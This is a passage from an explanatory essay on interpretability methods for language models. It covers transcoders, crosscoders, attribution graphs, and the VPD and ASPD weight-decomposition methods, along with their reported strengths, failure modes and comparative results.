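The seventh feature's activation is about 1.73 on (1, 1, 1). The other features reach at most 1, so the seventh takes the only place and the output is exactly (1, 1, 1). The seventh feature stays at zero on all the ordinary inputs. The transcoder now makes no errors on the sample, but it has memorised a case for which the block has no separate part.

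The mismatch shows up on new inputs. For (1, 1, −1), the block still returns three ones, but the transcoder matches only one of them. If $x_1$ rises slightly above 1 in the repeated input, only one of the block's outputs rises, but all three of the transcoder's do. Comparing the slopes of the outputs would therefore reveal an error that doesn't appear when comparing the outputs themselves on the sample.

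### Linking features across layers

An ordinary SAE may need a new copy of the same feature in every layer that carries it. Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, use one set of features to reconstruct several layers at once. Feature $i$ has one activation $f_i$ and a separate decoder direction $\mathbf{w}^{\ell}_i$ for each layer $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CC} = \sum_{\ell} \Big\|\mathbf{x}^{\ell} - \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{w}^{\ell}_i - \mathbf{b}^{\ell}\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \|\mathbf{w}^{\ell}_i\|$$

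This makes it easier to see where a feature first appears and how long it lasts. But the training target is still the activations. If two layers represent the coloured objects, combined features have the same advantage in both.

Researchers connect features in a graph to see how they produce an output. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues built such graphs, which they call sparse feature circuits, from ordinary SAE features. They estimate how strongly each feature affects a chosen output and keep the ones with the largest effects.

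Such a graph also needs error nodes, because later layers respond to whatever the SAE's reconstruction missed. These nodes have no description, so if most of the influence on an output passes through them, the graph may look tidy but explain very little.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach, attribution graphs, to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The "rabbit" feature in the earlier rhyme-planning example comes from this paper. Its graphs use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the input of one feed-forward block and contributes to the outputs of that block and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs trace the model's steps only partially. One reason is that transcoders imitate feed-forward blocks, so they don't explain why attention moved information from one token to another.

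*circuit-tracer*, an open software package, builds these graphs by computing the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on each other feature and on the output scores. Users can then set features to any value and see how the output changes. If the graph has a strong arrow from "rabbit" to the last word of a line, removing the "rabbit" feature should make that word less likely. A wrong graph can still predict the final word correctly, so the test should also check whether the features in between change as the graph predicts.

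Interventions matter because the arrows often come from slopes, which can give badly wrong estimates of a feature's effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) mentions the case of attention that has already settled on one token. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and a feature gives one of them a lead of 5 in attention score. That token gets 99.3% of the attention, but would get 50% without the feature. The slope at 99.3% is close to zero, so multiplying it by 5 predicts that removing the feature would lower the token's share by only about 3 percentage points.

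A graph can also skip steps that the model takes. *Cross-layer transcoders* can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model with true-or-false inputs. For example, suppose that one block checks whether $a$ and $b$ are both true, and the next combines the result with $c$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h + c - 1)$$

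A faithful transcoder would have two active features when all three inputs are true, one for $h$ and one for $y$. A cross-layer transcoder can produce the same outputs with one first-layer feature for "$a$, $b$ and $c$", which writes both results directly, and another for "$a$ and $b$ without $c$". Only the first of these is active when all three inputs are true, so this solution is sparser, for the same reason that the "red square" feature is.

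The resulting graph has no arrow from $h$ to $y$. Setting $h$ to zero in the model would reveal the mistake, because $y$ would disappear even with all three inputs true. Someone who intervened only on the transcoder's own features might miss it.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts and tries to identify which parts the model needs for each input. In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each part could be as large as the whole model, so the method needed a lot of computing resources. Stochastic parameter decomposition made the parts much smaller, but researchers applied it mainly to toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a third version, VPD, and used it on a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

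VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_j \mathbf{u}_j \mathbf{v}_j^{\top} + \Delta$$

Piece $j$ takes the input's component along $\mathbf{v}_j$ and outputs that amount along $\mathbf{u}_j$. Training keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small. A second neural network estimates each piece's importance to the output at each token as a number $g_j$ between 0 and 1. Training then scales each piece by a factor $m_j$, which can take any value from $g_j$ to 1, and penalises changes in the model's output. A piece therefore stays fully on if its importance is 1, and can be turned down partly or completely if its importance is 0.

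Some of these factors are random, and others are set adversarially to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces per token low and discourage any piece from being important too often.

VPD checks that the output stays the same whether the unimportant pieces are switched off or left on. If it only checked the output with all of them off, the method could produce a separate piece for every training text, each reproducing the right output by itself, like a lookup table. Leaving pieces on rules this out because they would interfere with each other.

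The same requirement rules out the four combined objects. A piece for the red square would be unimportant for the other three objects, so it must contribute nothing to them. Its direction $\mathbf{v}$ must therefore give zero for the red circle, the blue square and the blue circle. But

$$\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{s} = (\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{c}) + (\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s}) - (\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{c})$$

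so it must also give zero for the red square, and the piece would never do anything. Separate pieces for red, blue, square and circle have no such problem. They aren't the only solution, since a set of pieces could also treat circles as the default and mark only squares. The argument also assumes that the output depends on everything the pieces write.

VPD still depends on a text sample. If the model needs a piece only for text outside the sample, that piece would count as unimportant throughout the sample. Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights limits how much spurious structure the method can produce, but it doesn't show what a piece unused on the sample does.

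### What the pieces do

In the 67-million-parameter model, VPD found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were important for each token. Bushnaq and colleagues then varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. VPD therefore seems to avoid feature splitting, whereas transcoders used nearly all their features at both sizes tested.

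Excerpts would show little about what some pieces do. Two pieces in the second layer's attention are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Together they direct attention towards recent tokens across several attention heads, and removing one of them greatly reduced attention to the recent past. A piece can therefore be active on almost every token and still have a clear role in the computation, and the same may be true of dense SAE features.

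Other pieces are more specialised. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one feed-forward piece lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Bushnaq and colleagues also found a set of 14 pieces that predicts the bracket when all other pieces are off. But this small circuit failed when an adversary could switch other pieces back on, so it's a very incomplete account of the computation.

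The full decomposition has a similar weakness. The original model's prediction error is 2.71, and it rises to between 2.94 and 3.02 when only the important pieces are on. That's about what the model's error was after 8% to 12% of its training. An adversary searching for the most damaging combination of unimportant pieces changes the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Evidently, some supposedly unimportant pieces can change the output drastically in combination.

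Bushnaq and colleagues point out that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can add up tiny disturbances from many unused parts. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they propose that the decomposition should withstand the ablations researchers actually want to perform.

The main comparison was between VPD and transcoders. When each method used its usual training loss, VPD preserved the model's predictions better at the same sparsity. When the losses were matched, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training. The features of transcoders trained end to end were also less coherent than VPD's pieces.

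The paper includes no ordinary SAE for the same model. The nearest comparison is a 16-million-feature SAE for one layer of GPT-4, which preserved performance equal to 10% of that model's training. VPD's 8% to 12% seems better because it covers every layer, but the models are so different that I wouldn't conclude much from the comparison.

### Larger models, with activations back in the loss

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied parameter decomposition to larger models with a method called ASPD. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B, and separately all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. By late 2026, then, the method had been applied to a model with 8 billion parameters, but only to one of its matrices.

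ASPD combines an SAE with a decomposition of the weights. A sparse encoder reads an activation $\mathbf{r}$ from the residual stream, and feature $j$ switches piece $j$ on or off. Leaving out sparsity, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ASPD} = \Big\|W\mathbf{x} - \sum_j g_j\,\mathbf{u}_j(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{x})\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda_{act}\,\|\mathbf{r} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\|_2^2$$

where $g_j$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to a transcoder's reconstruction error, applied to a single matrix. The second is the ordinary SAE's. Neither needs the model's final output, which makes training easier in deep models.

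Cao and colleagues tested whether the pieces are interpretable by giving a language model four excerpts on which one piece is active and a fifth on which a different piece is active, then asking it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
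| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

They also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much other features changed. Compared with removing random pieces, ASPD's edits in Qwen were 6.7 times as well targeted, and VPD's were 0.9 times.

VPD clearly did badly here, but the tests suit ASPD. The first test gives higher scores to pieces whose excerpts resemble each other, which an SAE-like loss encourages. The second uses features from a separately trained SAE to judge whether an edit is precise. If an SAE divides the activations differently from the model, a piece that matches the model's division could score poorly. VPD's training also relies on the whole model's output, so it may need different settings when applied to a single matrix deep inside a large model.

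ASPD would probably choose the four combined objects. Its encoder can represent a red square with one active feature instead of two, and the matching piece can exactly reproduce the matrix's output for that object. Requiring that unimportant pieces can stay on would prevent this, but Cao and colleagues left out that requirement after finding that it had mixed or negative effects on their scores.
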